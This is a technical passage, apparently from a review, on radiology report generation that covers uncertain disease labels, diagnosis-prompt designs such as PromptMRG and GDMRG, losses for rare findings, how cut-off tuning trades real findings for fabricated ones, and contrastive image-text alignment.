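Counting "uncertain" as positive affects some findings far more than others. Of the Stanford reports, 4,647 are positive for pneumonia and 15,907 are uncertain, so 77% of the "positive" examples would be films on which the radiologist only suspected pneumonia or the wording was unclear. A classifier trained on them learns to label doubtful films as pneumonia, and a report generator that relies on that classifier will tend to fabricate the finding. For fracture, only 6% of the positives would be uncertain, so the rule makes little difference.

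Irvin and colleagues tested several ways of handling uncertain labels when training image classifiers, and compared the classifiers by AUROC on 200 studies that three radiologists had labeled from the images. For atelectasis, counting "uncertain" as positive worked better than counting it as negative (0.858 against 0.811). For consolidation, counting it as positive gave the worst result (0.899, against 0.932 for negative), although that difference could be due to chance.

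The likely reason is a stock phrase, "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation". The labeler marks both as uncertain, but the radiologists who reviewed the films often decided the patient had atelectasis and not consolidation. No single rule suits every disease. For cardiomegaly, treating "uncertain" as a separate class did best (0.854, against 0.828 for leaving those cases out). Many of these cases were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement".

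Warr and colleagues got their worst results on consolidation. Their image classifier had an F1 of 23.5% and their generator 5.6%, compared with 71.9% and 63.8% for pleural effusion. Uncertain labels may have contributed, but the team did not try another rule for handling them, and consolidation is also uncommon in MIMIC-CXR.

Counting "unmentioned" as negative does the most damage to rare findings. Most reports that don't mention a disease come from patients without it, but the Stanford labels come only from the impression, where a radiologist may leave out an old rib fracture. Suppose 1% of the reports that don't mention a fracture belong to patients who have one. About 1,800 fractures would then be labeled as absent and 7,364 as present, so training would teach the classifier to miss one fracture in five. For pleural effusion, the same 1% rate would mislabel about 790 effusions, compared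 with 77,028 labeled correctly.

With four label states, a film with an unreported fracture is labeled "blank". If the classifier learns to predict "blank" for such films, the decoder will tend to leave the fracture out. With two states, the film is labeled "negative", and the decoder's language prior determines whether the report omits the fracture or falsely says "no fracture". Four states also let the decoder express uncertainty.

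The drawback is that the classifier has to predict which findings a radiologist would mention, which depends partly on why the doctor ordered the X-ray. Some classes are also tiny. Only 210 of the 190,460 Stanford reports are negative for "pleural other". Jin and colleagues did not compare their four states with two, so their results don't show how much the extra states helped.

The same choice affects scoring. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) counts uncertain findings as positive when it computes F1, while Li and colleagues counted them as negative in their work on suppressing comparisons. If the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia" and the draft says "No pneumonia", the draft misses a finding under the first rule but makes no error under the second.

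### How many findings to label

A label constraint can act only on the diseases in its schema, so a classifier whose 14 outputs don't include goiter cannot flag one. The CheXpert rules can even label a report as normal when its only abnormality is a goiter, because they mark "No Finding" as positive when no listed disease is positive or uncertain. A generator trained on that label learns to write a normal report for such a patient.

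Jin and colleagues noticed that MIMIC-CXR reports describe abnormalities outside the 14 categories. They had Vicuna-13B, an open language model, label four more: the aorta, bone and spine, the hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs) and lung volume. With 18 categories, F1 on the original 14 rose from 0.444 to 0.451. This score doesn't cover the four new categories, so it doesn't show whether the generator got better at describing them.

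Newer work uses longer lists of findings. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the language model MedGemma to label 30 findings, with left and right treated separately. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* describes a labeler with 76 abnormality categories.

Much longer lists have existed since at least 2020, when Syeda-Mahmood, Wong and colleagues worked with clinicians to build a vocabulary of 78 core findings for *Chest X-ray Report Generation through Fine-Grained Label Learning*. Software added details such as location and severity, which produced 102,135 distinct labels. The team kept the 457 with at least 100 images each.

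On 2,964 reports from Indiana, clinicians found that the software had missed no findings. About 3% of its labels were wrong, mostly because it had overlooked a negation. Predicting the labels from images was harder, with an average AUROC of 0.805 for the core findings and 0.729 for the detailed ones. The list of 457 labels still left out the rarest findings because of the cut-off of 100 images.

A broad category such as "pleural other" has more examples because it groups several conditions, but it doesn't identify which one the patient has. It includes both scarring of the lung's lining after an old infection and a tumor of the lining. A decoder that receives "pleural other: positive" has to pick the condition from the image or from its language prior, which favors thickening because it is common. If the patient has a tumor and the draft report contains "pleural thickening" instead, the label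 score still counts the draft as correct.

Gao and colleagues point out that a coarse schema treats a left and a right effusion as the same finding, while a very fine one leaves few examples of each label and no link between related labels.

### The CXR-LT competitions

The CXR-LT competitions show how well classifiers learn longer lists of findings. The list had 45 findings in 2024 and 30 in 2026, plus six that competitors had to recognize without labels. For the 2026 list, Dong and colleagues kept 20 findings from earlier editions and added 10 from PadChest.

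The winning team's mean average precision was 0.585 on the 30 findings and 0.432 on the six unlabeled ones, compared with 0.483 and 0.311 for the runner-up. The winner's lead on the 30 findings came almost entirely from the six very rare findings among them. Without those, the two teams scored 0.525 and 0.521.

Some findings outside the very rare group were still hard. The winner scored 0.965 on support devices and 0.820 on pleural effusion, but 0.429 on fracture, 0.155 on bronchiectasis (widened airways) and 0.129 on masses, which can be cancerous. The runner-up scored only 0.041 on masses.

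A generator needs a decision about each patient, not just a ranking of films. At the competition's fixed cut-off, the winning classifier found only 30% of the positive cases, averaged over findings, with a precision of 59%. The third-placed team's classifier found 51% with a precision of 44%, and its F1 was higher (0.450 against 0.352). If a developer used the winner's yes-or-no answers in a generator without adjusting the cut-offs, the labels passed to the decoder would miss most of the abnormalities.

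Like any positive-or-negative scheme, the training labels could not mark a finding as uncertain. A film whose only abnormality was not among the 30 labels was marked negative for all of them, and Dong and colleagues warn against reading 30 negatives as a normal film.

### Training and scoring with the same labeler

Jin and colleagues used CheXbert both to make the labels that trained their classifier and to score the generated reports. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses CheXbert to decide which words of a report to weight more heavily in training, and again to compute F1. Using the same labeler for training and scoring is convenient, but it can hide the labeler's mistakes.

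Random labeling mistakes usually lower a score because they make correct drafts look wrong, but a mistake the labeler makes in both the draft and the reference report can raise it. For example, one CheXpert rule mistakenly finds a fracture in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". Suppose 20 patients in a test set have a real fracture and the reports of 20 others contain this phrase. A generator finds 5 of the fractures and invents none, so its true F1 is 0.40. It also writes the phrase for 10 of the 20 other patients. For these 10, the labeler marks a fracture in both the draft and the reference report and counts a correct finding, which raises the reported F1 to 0.55.

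A generator can also learn to favor wording that the labeler recognizes, which raises its score without improving its diagnoses. Gao and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in image-text alignment. Training with CheXbert labels worked best on MIMIC-CXR, whose test labels come from a similar labeler, but training with MedGemma labels worked better on outside data.

Jin and colleagues tested their MIMIC-CXR generator on IU X-Ray without further training. Its F1 fell from 0.476 to 0.211, but it kept its lead over the closest competitor, which fell from 0.447 to 0.180. This makes it less likely that the lead depended on the habits of one hospital's radiologists. The lead could still be an effect of the labeler, because CheXbert scored the IU X-Ray reports too.

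A second labeler helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. CheXbert and the CheXpert rules are a poor pair because CheXbert was first trained on the rules' labels. Before it was trained on radiologists' labels, it reproduced the rules' output with an F1 of 0.977. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* also reports GREEN and RadGraph scores, which do not depend on CheXbert.

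The best test of automatic labels is to compare them with labels that radiologists make from the images. Irvin and colleagues did this for 500 Stanford studies, using the majority vote of five radiologists. Their image classifier, trained only on automatic labels, matched or beat those labels on four of five findings, even when the team counted every uncertain label as correct. A classifier can therefore learn well from noisy labels, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over many films. But all five findings were fairly common, and rare findings have too few films for the mistakes to cancel out.

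A sample of radiologist-labeled reports can include too few cases of a rare finding. At the Stanford rate for "pleural other", a random sample would need about 7,700 reports to include 100 positive ones. It takes less of radiologists' time to check every report that at least one of several labelers marks positive, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases every labeler missed.

Radiologists' labels also need more than one reader. For the outside test set in CXR-LT 2026, two radiologists independently checked 159 NIH films for the six unlabeled findings. They agreed that a finding was present on 30 films and disagreed on 53. A third, more experienced radiologist reviewed the 53 and confirmed the finding on 49.

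## Adding a disease classifier to the generator

Once each training report has disease labels, developers can train a classifier to predict those labels from the image. Classifiers generally recognize diseases better than report generators do, so it makes sense to combine them. How much the reports improve depends on how developers connect the two models.

### Two ways to connect a classifier

*Auxiliary classification* is the older design. The image encoder feeds both a text decoder and a classifier, and the whole network trains on a combined loss:

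$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual word-by-word loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. To lower the classifier's loss, the encoder has to preserve the details that distinguish a pneumothorax from a normal lung. The decoder can then use those details too, but it doesn't have to. It never receives the classifier's predictions, so deleting the classifier after training would not change the reports. The decoder could write "No pneumothorax" even when the classifier puts the chance of one at 95%.

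With a *diagnosis prompt*, the classifier predicts the labels first, and the decoder receives them as input before it writes.

Giving the classifier's labels to the decoder as input ties the text more closely to the classifier because the decoder has much less to learn. Detecting a pneumothorax from image vectors is hard, and perfect detection lowers the text loss by only about 0.1 per report. With the label in its input, the decoder can get most of that reduction by learning not to start the sentence with "No" when the pneumothorax label is positive. The classifier handles the detection and is trained with its own loss, which stock phrases don't affect.

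*CARE-X* uses a recent version of auxiliary classification that puts the classifiers on the last layer of the language model instead of on the image encoder, so their loss also trains part of the language model. The paper credits the classifiers with better reports. They also produce probabilities, so a hospital can choose its own cut-off for calling a finding positive. But the language model writes the report without receiving the classifiers' outputs, so changing the cut-off does not change the report.

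### PromptMRG step by step

Jin and colleagues introduced diagnosis prompts to report generation in 2023 with PromptMRG. Later systems have passed its scores, but several of them reuse its design. It processes a film in five steps:

1. An image encoder (ResNet-101, a standard image-recognition network) turns the film into one vector per patch. The average of these vectors summarizes the film.
2. A separate model, already trained to match chest X-rays with reports, finds the 21 training reports that best fit the film. A small network condenses them into one vector, giving more weight to those most relevant to the film, and attaches it to the film's summary.
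3. The classifier has one output head for each of 18 categories. Each head chooses among the four label states.
4. The 18 answers become 18 special words, one per category. The team added four such words to the decoder's vocabulary, one for each state.
5. The decoder writes the report, basing each word on the patch vectors, the 18 label words and the text so far.

In the invented case, a perfect classifier would mark the effusion and the pneumothorax as positive and cardiomegaly as negative, and the decoder would start from those labels.

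The retrieved reports reach only the classifier, so the decoder cannot copy sentences about other patients from them. Passing retrieved material to the decoder is riskier. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, added retrieved evidence to the representation their decoder uses. Recall rose from 0.490 to 0.547, but what the paper calls the hallucination rate also rose, from 41.5% to 46.0%.

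PromptMRG trains on the combined loss, with $\lambda$ set to 4. Jin and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 12, and F1 varied by no more than 1.2 points.

The balance can matter much more in other systems. Both losses adjust the same encoder, and they can push it in opposite directions. Let $g_t$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the text loss and the classifier's loss, which show how each loss responds to a change in the network's parameters. A small training step of size $\epsilon$ then changes the text loss by about:

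$$-\epsilon\left(|g_t|^2 + \lambda\, g_t \cdot g_c\right)$$

If the two gradients conflict ($g_t \cdot g_c < 0$), a large $\lambda$ makes the decoder worse at predicting text. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a way to correct the gradients to remove this interference, and reports gains on both tasks.

Fan and colleagues instead let the network learn the weights of the two losses during training. Compared with fixed weights, learning both weights raised F1 from 0.467 to 0.483 and lowered the hallucination rate from 48.1% to 39.1%. Learning only the classifier's weight lowered F1 to 0.434.

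### What the prompts changed

Jin and colleagues built PromptMRG up in stages and tested each version on MIMIC-CXR. The scores are averages over reports, not over diseases.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 0.430 | 0.368 | 0.370 |
| With diagnosis prompts | 0.487 | 0.461 | 0.444 |
| With four extra categories | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.451 |
| With retrieval as well | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.464 |
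| With a loss that favors rare findings, but no retrieval | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.468 |
| Complete system | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.476 |

The prompts account for 0.074 of the total 0.106 gain. They also raised both precision and recall, which a generator cannot do just by reporting findings more or less readily, so the reports must have contained more correct information about the film.

The plain generator apparently had no classifier, so the table does not show whether the gain came from the prompts or just from training an encoder alongside a classifier. In another experiment, which helps separate the two effects, Jin and colleagues kept the 18 categories but varied what they passed to the decoder.

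| What the decoder received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.430 | 0.368 | 0.370 |
| One special word per category | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.451 |
| Labels written out, such as "Pneumonia: Positive" | 0.490 | 0.461 | 0.446 |
| Labels as numbers in a single vector | 0.471 | 0.454 | 0.434 |
| The image features the classifier uses | 0.418 | 0.352 | 0.357 |

The last version is close to auxiliary classification, because the decoder received the features used for the diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself. It did slightly worse than the plain generator. The features presumably contained everything the classifier needed, but the decoder could not use them. Explicit labels worked far better, and their exact format made little difference.

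*Abn-BLIP* (2025), which covers CT scans of the lung arteries, shows that the benefit can be small when the image features are already good. The team added an embedding (a learned vector) of the predicted abnormalities to a version that combined image features at several scales. Single-word BLEU rose from 0.590 to 0.594, and the F1 for classifying abnormalities stayed about the same (0.654 to 0.653). The paper credits the embedding with more descriptive reports, but a 0.004 gain in word overlap does not show that they contained fewer false findings.

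### Pushing the classifier toward rare findings

A classifier trained in the ordinary way shares the decoder's bias against rare findings. But developers can correct the classifier more easily, because it produces a separate score for each disease, while the decoder produces only probabilities for words.

Jin and colleagues used *logit adjustment*. A logit is the raw score that a classifier gives to each state before converting the scores to probabilities. For a film on which the finding is positive, the adjusted loss is:

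$$\ell = -\log \frac{\pi\, e^{f_P}}{\pi\, e^{f_P} + \sum_{y \neq P} e^{f_y}}$$

Here $f_P$ is the logit for "positive", the other $f_y$ are the logits for the other three states, and $\pi$ is the frequency of the finding. Without $\pi$, this would be the ordinary classification loss.

Suppose a film shows a finding and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 50%. The ordinary loss is 0.7. With the adjustment, it is 1.3 for lung opacity ($\pi = 0.36$) and 3.9 for pneumothorax ($\pi = 0.02$). Training therefore pushes the score up much harder when the missed finding is rare. The adjustment doesn't change the loss for films without the finding. It applies only during training, so the classifier's scores for rare findings stay higher on new films.

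With only two states, positive and not positive, the formula implies that a classifier that perfectly minimizes its average loss will favor "positive" when the odds of the finding exceed $(1+\pi)/2$. An ordinary classifier requires odds above 1. The probability needed therefore drops from 50% to 34% for pneumothorax, but only to 40% for lung opacity. For pneumothorax, the evidence in the film has to multiply the prior odds by about 26 instead of 50.

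Frequency is an imperfect guide to which findings need a larger adjustment, so Jin and colleagues updated $\pi$ during training. They first set $\pi$ to each disease's frequency in the training data. After each pass through that data, they replaced it with the classifier's average score for the disease on a separate set of films. A disease with low scores gets a smaller $\pi$ and a larger adjustment in the next pass, even if it is common.

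The adaptive version raised F1 by an average of about 8 points for the seven rarest categories, and by more than 12 points for some of them, including pneumonia and "pleural other". Edema and atelectasis also improved, while lung opacity got slightly worse. The improvement is clear in the macro average, but the F1 averaged over reports rose only from 0.464 to 0.476 because common findings dominate it.

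| Test set | Adaptive adjustment | Macro precision | Macro recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | No | 0.406 | 0.320 | 0.319 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Yes | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| IU X-Ray | No | 0.265 | 0.202 | 0.193 |
| IU X-Ray | Yes | 0.275 | 0.288 | 0.246 |

Without the adjustment, PromptMRG's macro F1 on MIMIC-CXR was no higher than that of its closest competitor, RGRG (0.318). So the prompts alone did not make PromptMRG better than RGRG on rare findings.

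On MIMIC-CXR, the gain came entirely from recall, and precision fell slightly. Fabricated findings increased more than that small drop implies. If 100 patients had a disease whose precision and recall matched the averages, the reports without the adjustment would identify 32 of them and wrongly assign the disease to 47 other patients. With the adjustment, they would identify 39 and wrongly assign it to 60. Averages don't translate exactly into counts, but this suggests nearly two extra false findings for each extra true one.

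### Disease links and asymmetric loss

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues published GDMRG, a successor to PromptMRG. It has the same type of encoder and decoder and the same 18 categories and four states. The changes are mostly in the classifier.

One change uses the fact that diseases occur together. The team counted how many training reports contain both finding $i$ and finding $j$, written $M_{ij}$, and scaled the count by how common each finding is:

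$$M'_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sqrt{M_{ii}\,M_{jj}}}$$

If 1,000 reports mention an effusion, 400 mention edema and 300 mention both, the link has a strength of 300/√(1,000 × 400), or 0.47. If 100 reports mention a fracture and 20 also mention an effusion, the strength is only 0.06. Tang and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of links and fed them to a graph neural network, which updates each finding's representation using those of the findings linked to it. The network's output supplies the classifier's weights, so the classifier looks for similar patterns in linked diseases.

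The evidence that this helps is mixed. The graph raised F1 from 0.547 to 0.561 with all 18 categories but lowered it to 0.522 with only the 14 CheXpert categories. F1 also depended on how many links the team kept. It was 0.515 with the strongest 30% and 0.541 with the strongest 5%, both below the 0.547 without a graph. The 0.561 is also the paper's main test result, so the team apparently compared the settings on the test films. If it also picked the best setting that way, the gain is probably overstated.

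A graph like this can also cause fabricated findings, because an enlarged heart can make the model report an effusion even if the film shows none. Tang and colleagues noticed some of this over-association when they used the graph without the component that directs the decoder to the relevant parts of the image.

Another change was a second classifier, which trains alongside the main one but does not write the prompts. GDMRG therefore combines both designs: the main classifier supplies the diagnosis prompt, and the other one only improves the image features. The second classifier uses an *asymmetric loss*, which Ridnik and colleagues introduced in 2021 for images that can have several labels. For a predicted probability $p$, the loss is:

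$$\ell_{\text{present}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma_+}\log p \qquad \ell_{\text{absent}} = -\,p_m^{\gamma_-}\log(1-p_m), \quad p_m = \max(p-m,\,0)$$

The developer chooses the margin $m$ and the exponents $\gamma_+$ and $\gamma_-$. When $\gamma_-$ is large, films without the disease that the classifier already classifies correctly add almost nothing to the loss.

Suppose the classifier gives each of 100 films a 10% probability of pneumothorax, and two of the films show one. Under an ordinary loss, the 98 normal films contribute 10.3 in total, more than twice the 4.6 from the two positive films. With $m = 0.05$, $\gamma_- = 4$ and $\gamma_+ = 0$, the normal films contribute almost nothing and the positive ones still contribute 4.6, so training raises the scores of films that look like the positive ones. If the scores of all the films rose to 50%, the normal films would contribute about 2.4, which keeps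 the classifier from calling every film positive.

Some films seem hard to classify only because they are mislabeled, and a loss that gives more weight to hard films also gives more weight to those errors. Tang and colleagues therefore capped the influence of any single film. F1 was 0.545 without the second classifier, 0.548 when the second classifier used an ordinary loss, 0.553 with the asymmetric loss and 0.561 with the capped version. Each increase is small, and the paper gives only one score per version with no range, so chance could explain each of them.

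### What a lower cut-off costs

Tang and colleagues also searched for the best probability cut-offs for assigning labels instead of using the standard ones. In the simplest version of their generator, this raised recall but lowered precision from 0.606 to 0.492.

The scores are micro averages, so they convert directly into counts. For every 100 findings in the reference reports, a generator with precision $P$ and recall $R$ reports $100R$ correctly and adds $100R(1-P)/P$ false ones.

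| Per 100 findings in the reference reports | Found | Missed | False | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cut-offs | 47 | 53 | 31 | 0.531 |
| Tuned cut-offs | 59 | 41 | 61 | 0.537 |

The tuned cut-offs found 12 more real findings and added 30 false ones. Fabricated findings roughly doubled, while F1 rose by 0.006.

F1 can rise even when most of the added findings are false. Let $t$ be the number of true findings in the drafts, $a$ the number of findings the drafts assert, and $n$ the number in the reference reports. F1 is then $2t/(a+n)$. Adding one more finding adds 1 to the denominator. If the finding has a probability $q$ of being true, it adds $2q$ to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises whenever:

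$$q > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

At an F1 of 0.531, an extra finding raises the score if it has more than about a 27% chance of being true. About 28% of the findings that Tang and colleagues added by tuning their cut-offs were true, just enough to raise F1. Tuning cut-offs to maximize F1 will therefore produce a generator that readily reports doubtful findings. That may be acceptable for a pneumothorax, but it is harder to justify for an old rib fracture.

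The same change looked better when the team averaged over reports instead, with F1 rising from 0.433 to 0.459. One likely reason is that a single correct finding can raise a report's score from zero to a substantial value.

The averaging method also affects how GDMRG compares with PromptMRG. In the paper's main comparison, GDMRG has an F1 of 0.561 and PromptMRG, which the team reran, has 0.469. But only GDMRG's figure is a micro average. A micro-averaged F1 equals the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which for PromptMRG is 0.498.

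PromptMRG's score is averaged over reports. The supplement to the GDMRG paper averages GDMRG's score the same way and gets 0.477, which reduces its lead from 9.2 points to 0.8. GDMRG then has lower precision than PromptMRG (0.473 against 0.503) but higher recall (0.546 against 0.493). Without the tuned cut-offs, GDMRG scores only 0.430. Most of its advantage over PromptMRG therefore comes from reporting findings more readily.

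### Other ways to hand over the labels

Several newer systems keep the diagnosis prompt but change its contents. *REVA-PO* (2026) uses a pretrained classifier to predict the 14 CheXpert categories, then inserts the names of the positive ones between the instructions and the image in the input to a large multimodal language model. In the invented case, the prompt would contain "Pleural Effusion" and "Pneumothorax". This method is simple and needs no new vocabulary, but when a disease is missing from the prompt, the language model has no information about whether the classifier confidently ruled it out or narrowly failed to detect it.

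*CogRad* (2026) passes on graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Each disease has a learned vector $e_k$, and the classifier's score $c_k$ controls how much of that vector reaches the language model:

$$p_k = e_k \odot \sigma(V c_k + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element, and $V$ and $b$ are learned. Diseases with low scores are scaled almost to zero. Moving a score from 0.49 to 0.51 barely changes this prompt, whereas it would flip a yes-or-no label. The language model can therefore learn to express uncertainty when a score is near the middle, if the training reports do so in such cases.

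Fan and colleagues have the classifier first decide whether the report should mention a finding, and if so, whether the finding is positive, negative or uncertain. They argue that a classifier choosing among all four states at once favors "not mentioned" because that state is so common.

Suppose the classifier gives a fracture a 40% chance of being unmentioned, 35% of being positive and 25% of being negative. Choosing the most probable of the three labels gives "unmentioned". The two-step method first decides whether the finding is mentioned, which has a 60% chance, and then chooses "positive" because it is more likely than "negative". Like logit adjustment, this lets the system report a finding that has well under a 50% chance of being present.

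The two-step classifier alone raised F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.460 to 0.467. The complete system reached 0.483, with a hallucination rate of 39.1% compared with 41.5% for the basic version. Its F1 was only slightly above PromptMRG's 0.476, and on IU X-Ray the system scored lower (0.202 against 0.211).

In *Radiology report generation using automatic keyword adaptation* (He, Wong and Yoo, 2025), image classifiers predict a list of keywords, and a language model turns the list into a report without receiving the image. To build the vocabulary, software extracts keywords from past reports and keeps only those in RadLex, a standard dictionary of radiology terms. He, Wong and Yoo group the keywords by frequency and train a separate classifier for each group, so rare terms don't compete with common ones.

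A radiologist can read and correct the keyword list before the language model writes anything. But the language model has no other evidence. If the list contains "effusion" but no size or side, any size or side in the report comes from the language prior.

### Using the classifier as a second opinion

A classifier can also check a draft that the generator has written. *RADAR* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal language model that writes each report twice. After the first draft, a separate classifier predicts the findings from the film and the clinical notes. The system keeps a sentence from the draft only if it describes a positive finding that the classifier also predicted. It then takes two reports on similar patients and extracts their sentences about other positive findings. The model receives both sets of sentences, lists the findings it predicts are present, and writes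 the final report.

Reporting a finding only when the generator and the classifier agree can remove many fabricated findings, but it also removes many real ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a rare finding, and the draft reports it in 60 of them and in 98 patients without it. A classifier with the same error rates, but with errors independent of the generator's, would agree on 18 of the 60 real cases and about one of the 98 false ones. Precision would rise from 38% to 95%, but recall would fall from 30% to 9%. In practice, the two models make some of the same mistakes because they use the same film and notes, so requiring agreement removes fewer false findings than in this example.

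RADAR therefore needs the sentences from similar patients, which can help the model recover findings that the agreement rule dropped. The table shows what each part added on MIMIC-CXR.

| Version | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| Lists its findings before writing | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| Also receives the agreed findings | 0.626 | 0.447 |
| Receives findings from similar patients instead | 0.623 | 0.456 |
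| Complete system | 0.627 | 0.460 |

Nearly all of the gain in micro F1 came from making the model list its findings first, which serves as a diagnosis prompt that the model generates itself. The agreement rule, the most distinctive part of the design, added only 0.005 to macro F1. Part of the improvement may come from two extra rounds of training that the basic model did not have. When Hou and colleagues gave the basic model the same extra training, the complete system still did more than 6% better, in relative terms, on four label scores.

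Tang and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. They train their decoder to predict the label words as well as the report. When they trained it to predict only the report, F1 fell from 0.561 to 0.556.

RADAR still has trouble with most uncommon findings. Its recall was 80% for pleural effusion but 24% for fracture and 17% for both consolidation and "pleural other". Pneumothorax was an exception, with 64% recall, but precision was only 41%. At those rates, for every 100 patients with a pneumothorax, RADAR would find 64 and report about 90 others who don't have one. The model also receives the findings from any previous report on the patient, so it may have identified some of the 64 from that report rather than the new image.

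### How the classifier's mistakes reach the report

A decoder that follows correct labels will usually follow wrong ones too. If the classifier marks the pneumothorax in the invented case as negative, the decoder will probably write "No pneumothorax", which is false and gives the reader no hint of doubt. Checking the draft against the same classifier would not reveal the error, because the two would agree.

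The cut-off experiment in GDMRG shows how closely a decoder follows its labels. Tang and colleagues applied the tuned cut-offs only when the trained generator read new films, which suggests that only the labels changed and the rest of the network stayed the same. With the changed labels, the reports contained 12 more true findings and 30 more false ones for every 100 findings in the reference reports. Jin and colleagues also looked at the attention weights of PromptMRG's decoder, which show how much the decoder draws on each part of its input. When it wrote the words for a disease, it gave far more weight to that disease's label than to the other labels.

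In one error that Hou and colleagues describe, the first draft correctly reported only an enlarged heart. The classifier wrongly predicted edema as well, and the agreement rule left it out because the draft had not mentioned it. But one of the retrieved reports on similar patients described edema, and the final report included it. The system had used the classifier's predictions to choose those patients, so the wrong prediction may have contributed to the error despite the rule. Hou and colleagues suggest that the model relied too much on the retrieved text and had learned that edema often accompanies an enlarged heart.

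How much a decoder relies on disease labels depends on the labels it receives in training. Labels taken from the radiologist's report almost always match the text, so the decoder learns to rely on them completely. *REVA-PO* trains its language model with the classifier's labels, including the mistakes, so the model can learn to rely partly on the image. This works only if the classifier makes about as many mistakes on the training films as it will on new ones. A classifier that was trained on those same films will look more reliable than it is.

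Developers can separate the classifier's errors from the decoder's by changing the labels the decoder receives. They run the generator once with its own predicted labels and again with correct labels from the reference reports. Any errors that remain in the second run come from the decoder. They can also flip a known share of the labels. If flipping 10% of them changes about 10% of the statements in the reports, the decoder is copying the labels and ignoring the image.

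Testing the generator with correct labels shows how much a better classifier could help, but not how well the system would work in a hospital. The same labeler usually produces both the correct labels and the score, so a decoder that copies its prompt will score almost perfectly without using the image.

A classifier may also perform much worse on films from another hospital. Fan and colleagues tested their system on 22 X-ray examinations from a local collection, and F1 fell from 0.483 to 0.071. Physicians found fewer unsupported comparisons with earlier films in its reports than in the baseline's (9 cases against 20) and fewer unsupported statements about devices (7 against 15), but unsupported statements remained common. The sample is too small for reliable estimates, though the drop in F1 is hard to explain by chance alone. A hospital considering such a system can first test the classifier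 alone on local films, which requires labels from its radiologists but no scoring of reports.

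## Aligning images with report text

A disease classifier learns only the findings on its list, while radiologists' reports also describe details such as size and side. *Image-text alignment* trains the image encoder on report text, so that an image's vector is similar to the vectors of text that accurately describes it and dissimilar to those of unrelated text.

### Matching each film to its own report

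The usual method is contrastive training, which became popular through CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on web images and their captions. It uses two encoders. One converts a film into a vector, and the other converts a report into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of $B$ films with their $B$ reports, and each film has to pick out its own report. The loss for film $i$ is:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

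Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between film $i$ and report $j$, usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors, divided by a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct report. A second loss of the same form trains the model to match each report to its own film.

With a batch of 128, a model that guesses gives every report a probability of 1/128, so its loss is $\log 128$, or 4.85. A model that always gave the right report a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

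This training needs no disease labels. Afterwards, a user can rank films for a finding by comparing each film's vector with the vector of the finding's name. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

Developers can align the image and text encoders first and attach the text decoder later. In *TRRG*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) did this with one random sentence from each report rather than the full text. They then froze both encoders and wrote phrases that combine each of 14 common diseases with a severity and a location. For each film, the system weights the phrases by how well they match the film and passes the best three to a language model, which writes the report.

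On MIMIC-CXR, the phrases raised the F1 for diseases from 0.354 to 0.384, and two changes to how the model combines them with the image raised it to 0.393. The baseline apparently used the same pretrained encoder, so this gain reflects the effect of the phrases, which work like a diagnosis prompt, rather than the pretraining. The weights add up to one across the 14 diseases, so they rank the diseases against one another without measuring whether any is present. As a result, the language model can receive disease phrases even when the patient is healthy.

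Another option is to add the alignment loss to the generator's own training, alongside the word-by-word loss. This trains the encoder to preserve whatever distinguishes one report from another.

Aligned encoders also let a system search for similar cases. It converts a new film into a vector, finds the training reports with the closest vectors, and gives them to the decoder as examples or, as in PromptMRG, to the classifier.

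### Why training separates films from true reports

In radiology, the standard target is often wrong. The report for the invented film with a left effusion, a right pneumothorax and a normal heart includes "Heart size is normal", and in a batch of 128 studies, dozens of other reports probably do too. Those statements are all true of this film, but the loss treats each one as a mismatch and pushes its vector away from the film's. Web captions seldom cause this problem, because the caption of one photo rarely fits another.

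Gao and colleagues counted these conflicts in 1,000 random batches from MIMIC-CXR, using CheXbert labels to decide which sentences were true of which films. The table gives the average number of other patients' films that each sentence fits.

| Sentence | Batch of 128 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| "No lung opacity" | 84.9 | 686.3 |
| "Lung opacity" | 13.7 | 111.2 |
| "Fracture" | 2.1 | 17.2 |

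In a batch of 128, training pulls a sentence about a fracture toward one film with a fracture and pushes it away from about two others that also show one.

These conflicts limit how far clinical knowledge can reduce the loss. An encoder that had learned every clinical fact and nothing else would give the same similarity to all $m$ texts in the batch that are true of a film, so the film's own text would get a probability of at most $1/m$. The loss could not fall below $\log m$, which Gao and colleagues call the semantic floor.

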